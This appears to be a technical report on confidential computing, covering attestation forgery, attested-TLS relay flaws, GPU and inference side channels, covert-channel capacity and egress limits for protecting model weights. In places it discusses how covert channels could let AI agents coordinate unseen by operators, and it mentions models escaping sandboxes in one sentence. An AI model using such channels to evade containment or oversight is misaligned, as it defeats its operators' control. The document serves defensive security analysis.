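2. The attacker writes a report that gives the measurement of the owner's approved software and includes a public key of the attacker's choosing, then signs it. No TEE has to be running.
3. The owner's service checks the report. The signature traces back to Intel, the measurement matches and the version numbers are current. A fresh challenge doesn't help, because the attacker can sign a new report for each one.
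4. The service encrypts the decryption key with the attacker's public key and sends it. If the attacker also has a copy of the encrypted weights, the attacker now has the model.

A cloud operator may already hold the encrypted weights, while an outsider would have to steal them and find a way to contact the key service. The Georgia Tech team attacked working services, mostly blockchain ones, and did not try to steal a commercial model. It showed that a BuilderNet node operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

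Securing Intel's attestation enclave would not have protected Secret, a blockchain network that runs private contracts inside SGX. Every validating machine on the network holds the same master key, and Georgia Tech researchers obtained it by attacking Secret's own enclave, without using the stolen attestation key. A company that loads one decryption key into many servers takes a similar risk, since an attacker can get the key from the least protected server.

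AMD's attestation keys are harder to read off the bus, because a separate security processor signs the reports. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan generation that runs the attacker's code on the security processor and reads the seed from which the chip derives its signing keys. Someone with the seed can presumably derive the key for any firmware version, which would defeat the version checks that owners rely on after a patch.

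### Why a genuine GPU report was not enough

The Georgia Tech team also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads with no TEE protection. It did so without extracting a key from a GPU or breaking its encryption.

A report from an NVIDIA GPU shows that a genuine GPU is running in its protected mode, but does not by itself show that this GPU is attached to the server the customer is talking to. The customer relies on software inside the processor's confidential virtual machine to check the GPU and send data only to it, and on the processor's attestation to prove that this software is running.

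An attacker with a forged TDX report could run different software. The researchers obtained a real GPU report from another computer and presented it as their own. Each report had a valid signature, but the two described different machines, and the customer had no independent way to notice the mismatch.

They demonstrated this on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in TDX, using a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a language model front end. A user of that front end could have checked both reports, found nothing wrong and typed a confidential prompt into an unprotected machine. Weights would be exposed in the same way if their owner released them to such a machine.

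NVIDIA can't fully fix this by strengthening the GPU's signing key, because the GPU's report was genuine. The GPU and the processor's TEE would need a link that the customer can verify without trusting the processor's report, or the GPU would have to receive and decrypt the weights itself. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft asks for accelerators that depend less on the processor for similar reasons.

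### Connections that end at the wrong machine

Research published in 2026 found flaws in attested TLS that give attackers another way to put the wrong machine behind a valid attestation report. Attested TLS is a group of protocols that add attestation to TLS, the standard method for securing internet connections. These protocol flaws are not side channels, but they weaken the same promise to the customer.

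In ordinary TLS, a server presents a certificate that states its identity. Some attested versions replace this certificate with an attestation report. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the client then learns what software the server runs but not which server it is. An attacker who controls the network can divert the connection to any other server that runs the same software in a TEE. The weakness appears in Intel's RA-TLS and in a draft internet standard.

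If every such TEE is secure, the diversion does little harm, since the data still ends up in approved software. But if an attacker has compromised even one, anywhere in the world, connections meant for any of the others become vulnerable. TEE.fail is one way to compromise a machine, and an attacker can do it at home.

A related attack relays a genuine report. To show that a report belongs to a particular connection, the server includes data about that connection in the report. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal analysis of seven ways to do this during connection setup. None stopped an attacker from making a client accept a report from a different machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that the attacker can forward the request to the genuine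 service, so the client still gets the expected answer and has little reason to suspect an attack.

The relay attack requires the server's temporary private key to leak. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that, with a well-designed protocol, leaking the key would take a physical attack, but this conclusion depends on excluding software bugs. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues say physical access is unnecessary, because a key can leak through defective software or weak random numbers. They cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, though they do not show that it exposed any particular service. Their assumption seems closer to how keys leak in practice.

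SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp messages with AI, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast as affected. The relay flaw is CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. In September 2026 Sardar and colleagues still considered both systems vulnerable. By then its authors had withdrawn the draft standard, and the software company Privasys had moved attestation to after the connection is set up, as the researchers recommend. The attestation report can then include evidence of a secret that only the two ends of that connection share.

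The same researchers compare severity scores to argue that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is less informative than it looks because TEE.fail has no severity score.

The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic gives model weights some protection against diversion. It encrypts the weights' decryption key with a public key from the attestation report, so an attacker who only diverts the connection cannot read the decryption key. The attacker could still obtain it if the matching private key leaks or if they can forge the report. Prompts that users send over an attested connection do not have this extra layer of encryption.

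### When a guarded data centre is enough

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail on October 28, 2025, the day the researchers published it. Intel said it still considered such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations because it also considered them out of scope. On this view, customers should rely on a well-guarded data centre.

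Bruce Schneier, a security expert, rejects that division of responsibility. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* he writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The vendors are right in the narrow sense that their published documents excluded these attacks. But Schneier has a point about how companies sell the technology, because a customer who hears that the cloud provider cannot see the data will probably assume that the provider's technicians can't see it either.

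Whether a guarded data centre is enough depends on who the customer is worried about.

**A trusted cloud.** A laboratory that trusts its cloud company's buildings and mainly fears intruders on the network can accept the vendors' answer only if it checks that the machine asking for the key is in one of those buildings. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) pointed out, some months before the attacks, that standard attestation does not show this. Without the check, the data centre's guards do not protect against an attacker who extracts an attestation key from a server at home.

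Several methods now fill this gap. AMD can issue a cloud company signing keys that identify the company in each report. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a server's owner sign a statement about a specific machine. *Mind the Gap* describes Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines the chipmaker's attestation with evidence from the data centre's operator. Sakurai's TEE Anchor works with chips from several makers. The organisation that runs a server signs a certificate containing the unique identifier of the server's processor, and the customer checks that it matches the identifier in the attestation evidence. This check added about five milliseconds on TDX.

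A key service that accepts only listed chips would block the theft described above at its third step. The manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to the chip it came from, so a report signed with a key from the attacker's own server identifies the attacker's chip, and the service would refuse it. The list does not help if the attacker has extracted a key from a listed chip, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines.

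KU Leuven says data centre maintenance staff could get the physical access that Battering RAM needs, and that the attack leaves no trace. A technician would normally have to shut a server down to fit an interposer, but technicians already replace memory modules as part of their job. For TEE.fail, the technician would also need control of the host's kernel, so a cloud company can make the attack harder by giving physical access and kernel control to different people. Cameras, locked racks and a rule that two people must be present also help. The model's owner cannot verify any of these measures through attestation and must trust the cloud company's procedures, as with an ordinary server.

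A software attack on the signing keys, like the one on AMD's Milan processors, makes physical security less relevant because an administrator who can carry it out does not have to open the server.

If a state seizes a server that is switched off, memory encryption works fairly well, because the state can see any remaining ciphertext only once, which is the case Intel designed for. But the secrets behind the attestation key survive a loss of power. Johnson and colleagues explain that Intel derives the key from secrets fused into the processor or, in machines with several processors, from platform keys kept in encrypted storage. The state could restart the server, extract the attestation key with an interposer and use it to request the weights from the owner's service. To prevent this, the owner has to remove the seized chips from its list of trusted chips before anyone uses them. TEE Anchor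 lets the machines' operator withdraw their certificates without waiting for the manufacturer.

A state that compels the cloud company to cooperate is in a stronger position, because the servers stay on the approved list and nobody reports them missing. KU Leuven mentions large-scale government surveillance as another route to physical access. Data centre guards offer no protection if they work for the adversary. Some governments also have influence over the chipmakers. Sardar (2026) argues that European customers depend on manufacturers outside Europe, and that data meant for servers in the United States could be relayed anywhere.

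Two rival companies or countries might use trusted execution environments (TEEs) to prove that they are keeping an agreement about what AI models they train or run. Each would send the other attestation reports from its own servers. The suspected cheater would own the hardware, so it would have unlimited physical access, plenty of time and a strong reason to cheat. With a stolen attestation key, it could report a permitted workload while running a forbidden one. Vendors rely on data centre security to prevent physical attacks, but that defence fails completely here because the suspect would control the security.

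Open blockchain networks are the closest real example. They let strangers add a server from any location as long as it has a valid attestation report. The operators do not trust each other, and some could profit from cheating. Georgia Tech showed that an operator could cheat for under $1,000. After that disclosure, several of these networks began to verify where their servers are.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register that links processors to physical locations. According to Sakurai, registration can require members to witness a machine in person or attach tamper-evident tags, and new entries need a majority vote. Rival states could adapt this by placing servers in a jointly guarded building or on a neutral party's premises. They would also have to inspect the machines before installation, because someone could have extracted a key earlier. Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's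 platform information when it is deployed, so that keys taken before then no longer work. Attestation could then help the rivals check what software is running, but only as long as each side can keep the other away from the hardware.

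## Leaks from accelerators and from language model inference

A running language model can leak its architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), its parameters, users' prompts, and the tokens, or pieces of words, that it generates. Reports of "model theft" through side channels often concern only the architecture. An attacker who learns the architecture still has to train the network, and the architecture of open models such as Llama is already public.

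Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University, who studies these attacks, surveys the field on the blog Computer Architecture Today. Researchers have recovered model architectures through cache timing, memory access patterns and the way GPUs switch between programs. But Rakin writes that no existing side channel can recover the parameters of a large language model at scale.

### What GPU confidential computing leaves visible

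In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the GPU keeps the model in a protected region of its memory. A firewall stops the host from reading that region over PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. Data crossing the connection passes through a buffer in ordinary memory that the host can read, so the sender encrypts it first. This encryption should prevent an attack that *TEESlice* (2024) cites, in which Zhu and colleagues read the exact values of a model's weights from unencrypted PCIe traffic.

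Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined what a hostile host can still see, using a single H100 attached to an SEV-SNP guest. They scanned the GPU's control registers as an attacker would. With the protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, while 1,042 fields still returned values whose meaning NVIDIA has not published. They also found several kinds of information outside the encryption:

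- **Commands to the GPU's management processor.** The contents are encrypted, but the headers and queue positions are not. A host can follow when the driver issues commands, and might be able to repeat, reorder or skip some by changing the queue positions.
- **Transfer sizes.** Transfers through the management processor took about the same time for anything from 8 to 256 bytes, but noticeably longer for 4,096 bytes. A host that times them can therefore learn something about their size.
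- **Memory clean-up.** The driver signs its instructions to erase freed memory but does not encrypt them, so the host can see when this happens. It could also tamper with the signals that report completion.

Gu and colleagues did not show that any of this reveals model weights or prompt text. However, they could not inspect the route that carries most of the weights and user data, because NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software manages it. They recommend encrypting the remaining metadata and either making the management processor's response times constant or adding noise to them. Neither change would hide the GPU's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

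Papers disagree about whether the GPU also encrypts its own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the H100 does not, but that its Blackwell successor does. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) likewise describes weights as encrypted in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026) says that both generations leave the weights there in plaintext and rely on access control, because decrypting them each time the model used them would be too slow. The difference matters most against an attacker who can open the chip package and probe the memory, an attack that NVIDIA's threat model excludes. The firewall should stop a hostile host in either case, provided the guest is really using a protected GPU and has not accepted a forged attestation.

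### Leaks between tenants on a data-centre GPU

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature lets cloud companies divide one GPU into separate hardware slices for different customers. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found two channels between these slices on the GH200, a module that combines a 72-core processor with a Hopper GPU.

Both channels come from a feature that moves data closer to where a program uses it. Hardware counters track how often the GPU reads data from the processor's memory. By default, the driver moves that data into the GPU's memory after 256 reads. The counters can track only roughly 360 to 380 regions of memory at once, and all the slices share them, so one customer can displace another's counters and affect whether the other customer's data moves. The customers also share the driver, so a request from one can delay the driver's response to another.

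Two cooperating programs in different slices could send about 8,500 bits per second through the counters with 1.5% of the bits wrong, or 15,500 bits per second with about 5% wrong. The driver delays carried 8,100 bits per second with 4% wrong. A spy without a cooperating sender could identify, with about 90% accuracy, which of several language models a neighbour was running. It could also estimate the length of the text the model was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but it did not recover the text or the weights.

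The researchers tested a setup in which customers had separate containers but shared one GPU driver. NVIDIA has a technology that gives each guest its own driver, but it doesn't support Arm processors like the GH200's. Giving each customer a whole machine would remove the shared counters and driver, but it would leave some expensive hardware idle.

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection. NVIDIA's point about coarseness is reasonable when the concern is another customer's prompts, but less convincing for containment, because an agent that controls the sending program can encode any data in a coarse signal.

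Separate virtual machines do not always prevent leaks between GPUs. *NVBleed* (2025) reports a leak through NVLink that crossed between two virtual machines and let an attacker identify the 3D characters a victim's GPU was drawing. Those experiments used the first two generations of NVLink, found in the P100 and V100. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) concerns a newer route, between GPUs that share the host's memory.

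### Recovering weights from electromagnetic emissions

The most direct evidence that GPUs leak weights comes from small devices. A chip's electromagnetic emissions depend slightly on the values it is processing. An attacker who knows a network's inputs can try different values for one weight, predict how the emissions would vary across many inputs for each value, and compare the predictions with recordings. The correct value should match best, and the attacker then repeats the process for the next weight.

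In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues used this method on two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers used in products like cameras and drones. They targeted EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with millions of parameters, and recovered 9,564 of them from two layers on the older Jetson Nano and 316 from one layer on the Jetson Orin Nano.

The attack requires physical access to the device, knowledge of the network's architecture and, in the team's version, an identical device to practise on. The researchers removed the heatsinks and placed a probe a short distance from the chip. Recording took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano. Each weight then took five or six minutes of computing. At that rate, one machine would need roughly a decade for a million weights, although an attacker could split the work between many machines.

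Weights in deeper layers were harder to extract from the Orin Nano because the chip combined four of them in each step. The attacker would have to guess all four together, from about 4 billion possibilities instead of 256. The team said that extracting the whole network was beyond its own resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended this to Tensor Cores, the specialised units that do most of the matrix multiplication in language models. They tested a network with only two layers, each with 32 small filters, again on a Jetson Orin Nano. In a separate experiment, they detected leakage from a desktop RTX 4090 GPU running a language model, from a metre away and through glass. They describe the language model work as exploratory.

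A data-centre GPU would be a harder target because it has many more processing units running at once. *BarraCUDA* suggests that an attacker might need several probes to cover them. But an attacker may not need every weight. *Kraken* points out that companies often customise an open model by training a small set of additional weights, which may be the only secret part. The attack is therefore more relevant to a customised open model on a device in a customer's possession than to a frontier model in a guarded data centre.

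Horvath and colleagues suggest shielding the device, adding electrical noise, shuffling the order of multiplications or mixing the weights with random values during the calculation. The last of these would slow the model down. NVIDIA advised preventing physical access.

### Recovering weights from protected machines

Some software attacks target model weights inside TEEs. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) shows that a hostile operating system can recover a neural network's weights from an SGX enclave by watching which memory pages the enclave uses. An activation function transforms the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs before passing it on. If the function's code accesses memory differently depending on that sum, the accesses can reveal the weights.

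HyperTheft, published in 2024 by Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues, used ciphertext side channels to generate weights that make a copy behave like the original network, without trying to match each original weight. AMD's ciphertext hiding should block the software version of this attack.

Rakin considers this kind of functional copy a more realistic goal than exact recovery. Partial information, such as which weights are zero or how many bits each weight uses, could help an attacker train a copy. The training would still require suitable data and, for a large language model, a great deal of computing power.

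There is no publicly known case of anyone recovering the weights of a frontier-scale model through a side channel. The largest parameter count reported for the Jetson boards is under ten thousand, while frontier models have many billions. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to publish a success, so the public record cannot rule one out. For now, a more plausible way to get a frontier model's weights is to steal the much smaller key that decrypts them.

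### A key-reuse error in partially protected models

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) broke the protection on the weights of much larger models without using a side channel. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, they attacked designs that keep a small part of the work in a TEE and send the rest to an unprotected GPU. The GPU holds the weights in a shuffled order, and only the TEE stores the order needed to arrange the data to match.

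To hide that arrangement, the TEE adds random noise *m* to its data *a* before sending it to the GPU. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights *W* and returns *aW* + *mW*. The TEE then subtracts *mW* to get *aW*. But calculating *mW* for new noise each time would take the TEE as much work as the multiplication it offloaded to the GPU.

The designs save time by preparing a fixed set of noise vectors *m*₁, ..., *m*ₖ and their products with *W* in advance. For each message, the TEE combines them in new proportions:

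*m* = *α*₁*m*₁ + ... + *α*ₖ*m*ₖ

The noise differs each time but always comes from the same small set of directions. An attacker who collects enough messages can work out those directions, remove the noise and recover the secret order of the weights. The team recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes and showed that the method scales to models with 405 billion parameters.

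This is key reuse, a well-known mistake in cryptography. Saini and colleagues assume that the TEE itself leaks nothing, through side channels or otherwise, so reducing leakage from the hardware would not help. Using fresh noise each time would help, as would keeping the whole model inside a TEE that includes the GPU. The result shows a risk of protecting only part of a model, and does not apply to confidential computing that covers all of it.

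### Recovering prompts and replies

Text is much easier to recover than weights. A prompt may contain only a few hundred tokens, and an attacker with a copy of the model can use it to test guesses about what the user wrote.

A language model starts by looking up each token's row of numbers in a table. An observer who can tell from the processor's cache which row the model read can therefore identify the token. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2025 that exploited this. In *I Know What You Said*, Gao and colleagues watched a locally run model from another program on the same machine. In *Spill the Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar used Flush+Reload, the cache attack that needs memory shared with the victim, and recovered up to 40% of English text. Both attacks require the observer to share a processor cache with the model,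 so they do not work over an ordinary user's connection to an online service.

A hostile host can watch a confidential virtual machine in a similar way. Hornetz and colleagues built TDXRay to study leaks from Intel TDX, and used it to recover prompts and replies by monitoring the software that splits text into tokens. The attacker first had to send queries to the same service to locate the relevant data in memory.

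*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) attacks a later stage of the calculation. For any token, many of a model's neurons output zero. The serving software PowerInfer saves time by not reading the weights those zeros would multiply, so which weights it reads depends on the text.

In the models the team tested, a hostile host can use page faults to tell whether a particular neuron was active, because the relevant weights for each neuron take up six or eight kilobytes, which is more than one page. The attacker then runs another copy of the model and tries likely tokens until one activates the same neurons.

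The researchers ran five models, with roughly seven to eight billion parameters each, inside a TDX guest. They recovered both prompts and replies almost perfectly by monitoring just 100 neurons in the first layer, scoring above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures how closely two texts match and has a maximum of 1. The monitoring slowed the models by only 3.7% to 7.2%, so a user might not notice. When the researchers monitored fewer neurons, some errors changed important details, such as a reconstructed question that had the year 2001 instead of 1984.

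The attack has several preconditions:

- The model must run at least partly on the server's main processor. When the researchers assumed that the most active half of the neurons ran on a GPU, they could still read the text from three models perfectly, but recovered almost nothing from OPT-6.7b.
- The serving software must skip inactive neurons. Llama 2 and Gemma rarely produce exact zeros, so the team modified the software to ignore the weakest half of their activations.
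- The attacker needs the weights of the base model. The attack still worked on models with private customisations, although it sometimes needed more neurons.

These conditions fit a company that runs an open model on a rented confidential virtual machine to keep its prompts private, but not a frontier developer that keeps its weights secret and runs its models entirely on GPUs. Jo and colleagues think an attacker without the weights could instead learn the activation patterns by sending queries to the service.

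Alhalawani and colleagues recovered text without running any software on the victim's device. They placed a magnetic probe against the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B. They identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 health and privacy keywords the model had generated. For words missing from their training recordings, the right token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 was among their top 100 guesses 67% of the time. They could also infer the general meaning of the prompt from the emissions.

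The experiment was simpler than a real conversation. The team fixed the processor's speed and wrote prompts that made the model reply with exactly two tokens, the second of which was always the keyword. The results show that emissions carry information about text, but an attacker would probably do worse on a long reply from a device running normally.

Whisper Leak, by McDonald and Bar Or, needs no access to the machine. Chat services usually send a reply in pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words, but someone watching the network can still see the size and timing of each packet. McDonald and Bar Or used these patterns to infer the topic of a user's prompt. A TEE cannot prevent this, because the observer watches traffic that has already left the protected machine.

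| Attack | Observer | What the observer also needs | What leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I Know What You Said" | Another program on the same machine | The model's weights | Prompts and replies |
| "Spill the Beans" | A program sharing a cache and memory with the model | A way to monitor the model's table of tokens | Up to 40% of English text |
| TDXRay | The host of a TDX guest | The ability to query the service | Prompts and replies |
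| SparSEEty | The host of a TDX guest | The base model's weights, and software that skips inactive neurons | Nearly all of the prompts and replies |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Someone with a probe against the device | Training recordings from a similar device | Individual reply tokens; the general meaning of prompts |
| Whisper Leak | Someone watching the network | Replies sent in pieces | The topic of the prompt |

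### How faster serving creates new leaks

A basic language model performs the same sequence of operations for every token. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this regularity to speed up a protected model on a phone, by loading each set of weights shortly before the model needs it. Its threat model excludes side channels. The regularity also helps privacy, because the pattern of memory accesses reveals little about the text.

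Many techniques for serving models faster work by skipping or reusing calculations, which makes the model's behaviour depend on its input. Jo and colleagues list several besides sparsity:

- **Caching.** A service can store its intermediate results for text it has already processed. If users share this cache, one user can send a guess and measure the response time. A fast response suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.
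- **Mixture of experts.** These models send each token to only a few of their internal subnetworks, so the choice of subnetwork depends on the text. Researchers have also shown that an attacker whose requests share a batch with another user's can interfere with that user's tokens and even steal them.
- **Speculative decoding.** A fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. Predictable text produces more correct guesses, and Wei and colleagues showed that an observer can tell correct guesses from wrong ones and learn about the prompt.
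- **Skipping zeros in hardware.** Some accelerators save memory traffic by leaving out zeros. Hua and colleagues used this to learn the ratio between a network's weights and its biases (the constants added to each neuron's total), so an optimisation can leak parameters as well as text.

Researchers have tested few of these techniques inside TEEs. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey from May, says that nobody had systematically studied leaks from attention, caching or speculative decoding in that setting. In August, SparSEEty presented an attack on a different optimisation. A feature may therefore have no published attack in a confidential virtual machine only because nobody has looked for one.

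The simplest remedy for SparSEEty is to stop skipping inactive neurons, but this gives up a speedup of up to twofold. Jo and colleagues also suggest storing the neurons' weights in a random order and encrypting the model file, so that the host cannot tell which page belongs to which neuron. An attacker who can query the model could still learn the order, because it stays the same between requests. Oblivious RAM, which keeps changing where a program stores and reads its data, would give stronger protection but add more overhead. Running the model entirely on a GPU would also stop this attack, although the team notes that very sparse models can run more efficiently on a CPU.

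Other leaks need different fixes. Developers can protect the table of tokens by replacing the lookup with a calculation that accesses memory in the same way for every token. A service can give each user a separate cache, but it then repeats work that users could have shared. It can also make network traffic less revealing by padding packets to a standard size, which uses more bandwidth, or by sending several tokens at a time, which makes the reply appear less smoothly.

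## How much a slow channel can carry

Researchers have used side channels to recover keys and prompts, but not the weights of a large model, largely because the weights are so much bigger. A decryption key is a few dozen bytes long, while a frontier model's weights may fill a terabyte or more.

### Rate, noise and capacity

The simplest estimate of how long a leak takes is

*t* = *S* / *R*

where *t* is the time, *S* is the size of the secret and *R* is the rate at which the channel leaks it.

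Real channels also make errors. If a channel sends zeros and ones, and each has the same chance of arriving as the other, the most it can carry is

*C* = *R*(1 − *H*(*p*))

Here *R* is the number of raw bits sent per second, *p* is the fraction that arrive wrong, and *C* is the capacity, the number of bits per second that can get through reliably. *H*(*p*) is the information that noise removes from each bit:

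*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The formula assumes that errors are independent. It follows from the general definition for channels of this kind in *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994), which takes the information that goes in, subtracts what the noise removes, and divides the result by the average time per symbol.

A channel that sends 1,000 raw bits per second and gets 11% of them wrong can carry about 500 bits of information per second, because the binary entropy *H*(0.11) is almost exactly 0.5. The loss is much larger than 11% because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong. At 50% errors, *H* reaches 1 and the channel carries no information, because the received bits are no better than random guesses.

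Sending faster can carry more information even if it causes more errors. The channel that Nazaraliyev and colleagues built from a GPU's shared counters sent 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, or 15,500 with about 5%. By the formula, the slower setting carries about 7,500 bits of information per second and the faster one about 11,000.

To get close to capacity, the sender has to add redundancy so the receiver can correct errors. The sender in a covert channel can do this, but an attacker using a side channel has to repeat the measurement instead.

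### A key and a weight file at the same speed

VMScape, the attack from a guest on its host's QEMU process, read memory at 32 bytes per second. At that rate, an attacker who has located a 32-byte key can read it in one second. A one-terabyte weight file (10¹² bytes) would take about 31 billion seconds, or 990 years. Copying the file in 30 days would require about 386 kilobytes per second, 12,000 times VMScape's rate.

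Some attacks are much faster than VMScape. *Training Solo*, a paper from the Amsterdam security group VUSec, describes Spectre attacks that leaked kernel memory at up to 17 kilobytes per second on recent Intel processors. Even at that rate, copying a terabyte would take more than 20 months.

| Rate | 32-byte key | Page of text (3 kilobytes) | Small set of custom weights (100 megabytes) | Weight file (1 terabyte) |
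|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 25 years | 250,000 years |
| 32 bytes per second | 1 second | 94 seconds | 36 days | 990 years |
| 17 kilobytes per second | 2 milliseconds | 0.2 seconds | 1.6 hours | 1.9 years |
| 386 kilobytes per second | Under 0.1 milliseconds | 8 milliseconds | 4 minutes | 30 days |

Side channels therefore threaten a large model's weights mainly through the keys and credentials that unlock them. These include the key that decrypts the stored weights, an attestation key that can be used to obtain that key, and an administrator's login token. An attacker who steals one of these can then copy the weights over an ordinary connection. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours.

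### The thresholds of the 1980s

The US Department of Defense (1985) set thresholds for covert channels in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which it used to judge computers that held classified information. The thresholds applied to systems that handled several levels of classification at once, where a program with access to secret data might signal to a program without that access.

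The criteria classed a channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeded 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and the department thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common terminal displayed it. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Wherever possible, the system was supposed to be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit every ten seconds.

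The department tolerated slow channels because many were too deeply embedded in a system's design to remove easily, and slowing them down often slowed the system for its legitimate users too. Auditing was meant to let administrators catch a serious leak without slowing the system.

Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, give an example of the tradeoff. In their database, a user with low clearance can change a record only if every user with higher clearance accepts the change. A malicious program at the higher level can signal a 1 by refusing. The system can obscure the signal by having other users refuse at random. If 13 other users each refuse 10% of the time, the channel's capacity falls to about 15% of its noiseless value. But when nobody is cheating and everyone refuses at that rate, an ordinary change takes almost five attempts on average.

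Several recent channels are fast by the 1985 standard. VMScape leaks 32 bytes (256 bits) per second, and the GPU counter channel's slower setting is 85 times the threshold for "high".

The old thresholds are a poor guide to what is safe today because they don't account for the size of the secret. A channel of 1 bit per second can carry a 256-bit key in just over four minutes, and one at the auditing threshold takes 43 minutes. Auditing is also hard to rely on for leaks inside a processor. The tests in L1TF Reloaded, for example, went undetected.

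### When a few bits are enough

Capacity measures the rate a channel can sustain over a long time, so it can be misleading for short messages. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with an error-free channel whose first bit takes one unit of time, the second two, the third four, and so on. The average rate falls towards zero, so the channel's capacity is zero, but it can still deliver any four-bit message in 15 units of time.

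"Covert Channels - Here to Stay?" proposes judging a channel by a "small message criterion" as well as by capacity. A system's designers would decide how long a message they can tolerate leaking, in how much time and with what accuracy. They could tolerate quite a long message from a weight file, but a message leaking part of a key would have to be shorter than the key.

A leak of only a few bits may be enough to break containment. One bit can tell another program to start, and three bits can select one of eight plans agreed on beforehand. At 1 bit per second, a channel carries about 11 kilobytes a day, or three to four pages of text. A channel too slow to steal weights could therefore still let two agents coordinate when their operator believes they are separate, provided they have a shared code and a reason to use it.

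### Limits on outgoing data

The size of a weight file also gives defenders an advantage. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states the principle behind limits on outgoing data: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. (Ten gigabytes is also enough for more than 300 million keys.)

Anthropic adopted a version of this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. According to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had put "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Its security systems can also block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic eventually wants the limits to be low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still have great difficulty copying a model before being detected. It did not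 give the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. The security rules were designed to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers.

Since its models broke out of their sandboxes in July 2026, OpenAI has announced that it is isolating sandboxes further, restricting their internet access and tightening access to model weights. These measures restrict who can reach the weights and where data can go, rather than how much data can leave.

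A cap works mainly by giving defenders time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates a thief's chance of finishing undetected as (1 − *p*)ᵀ, where *p* is the daily chance of detection and *T* is the number of days the theft takes. If *p* is 1%, a theft lasting 30 days succeeds about 74% of the time, and one lasting a year about 3%. In practice the daily chance of detection would vary, but a longer theft would still be riskier.

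Outgoing data is hard to cap tightly because customers need it. Companies serving models often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*), but a cap would have to be below 3 gigabytes a day for a terabyte to take a year to steal. A thief who controls the server could also stay within the cap by hiding weights inside replies that look normal.

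Rinberg and colleagues propose recomputing replies on a separate, trusted server with the same random seed, and flagging words that the model was unlikely to have produced. In their test on a 30-billion-parameter model, this left a thief less than 0.5% of the traffic to hide data in. If a service sends a terabyte a day, the minimum time to steal a one-terabyte model rises from about one day to more than 200. By then the model might have lost much of its value.

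*Haiku to Opus* suggests tighter limits for stronger models. The strongest would answer only questions from a weaker model, using very few bits, and the weaker model would write the full reply for the user. This could make stealing the stronger model's weights extremely slow. It would do less for containment, since the few permitted bits could carry a signal.

None of these limits counts data that moves through a cache or a branch predictor. A network meter measures packets, and a hardware channel between two virtual machines on the same server doesn't send any. If the receiving virtual machine belongs to another cloud customer, it can send the data out over that customer's connection, which the model's owner does not meter.

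A dedicated site can close this gap if every machine that might receive a signal is also behind the meter. The data would then have to cross the meter eventually, unless it left as electromagnetic emissions or someone carried it out. The cap still wouldn't stop a stolen key from getting out, so the owner should also keep the encrypted copies of the weights behind the cap.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

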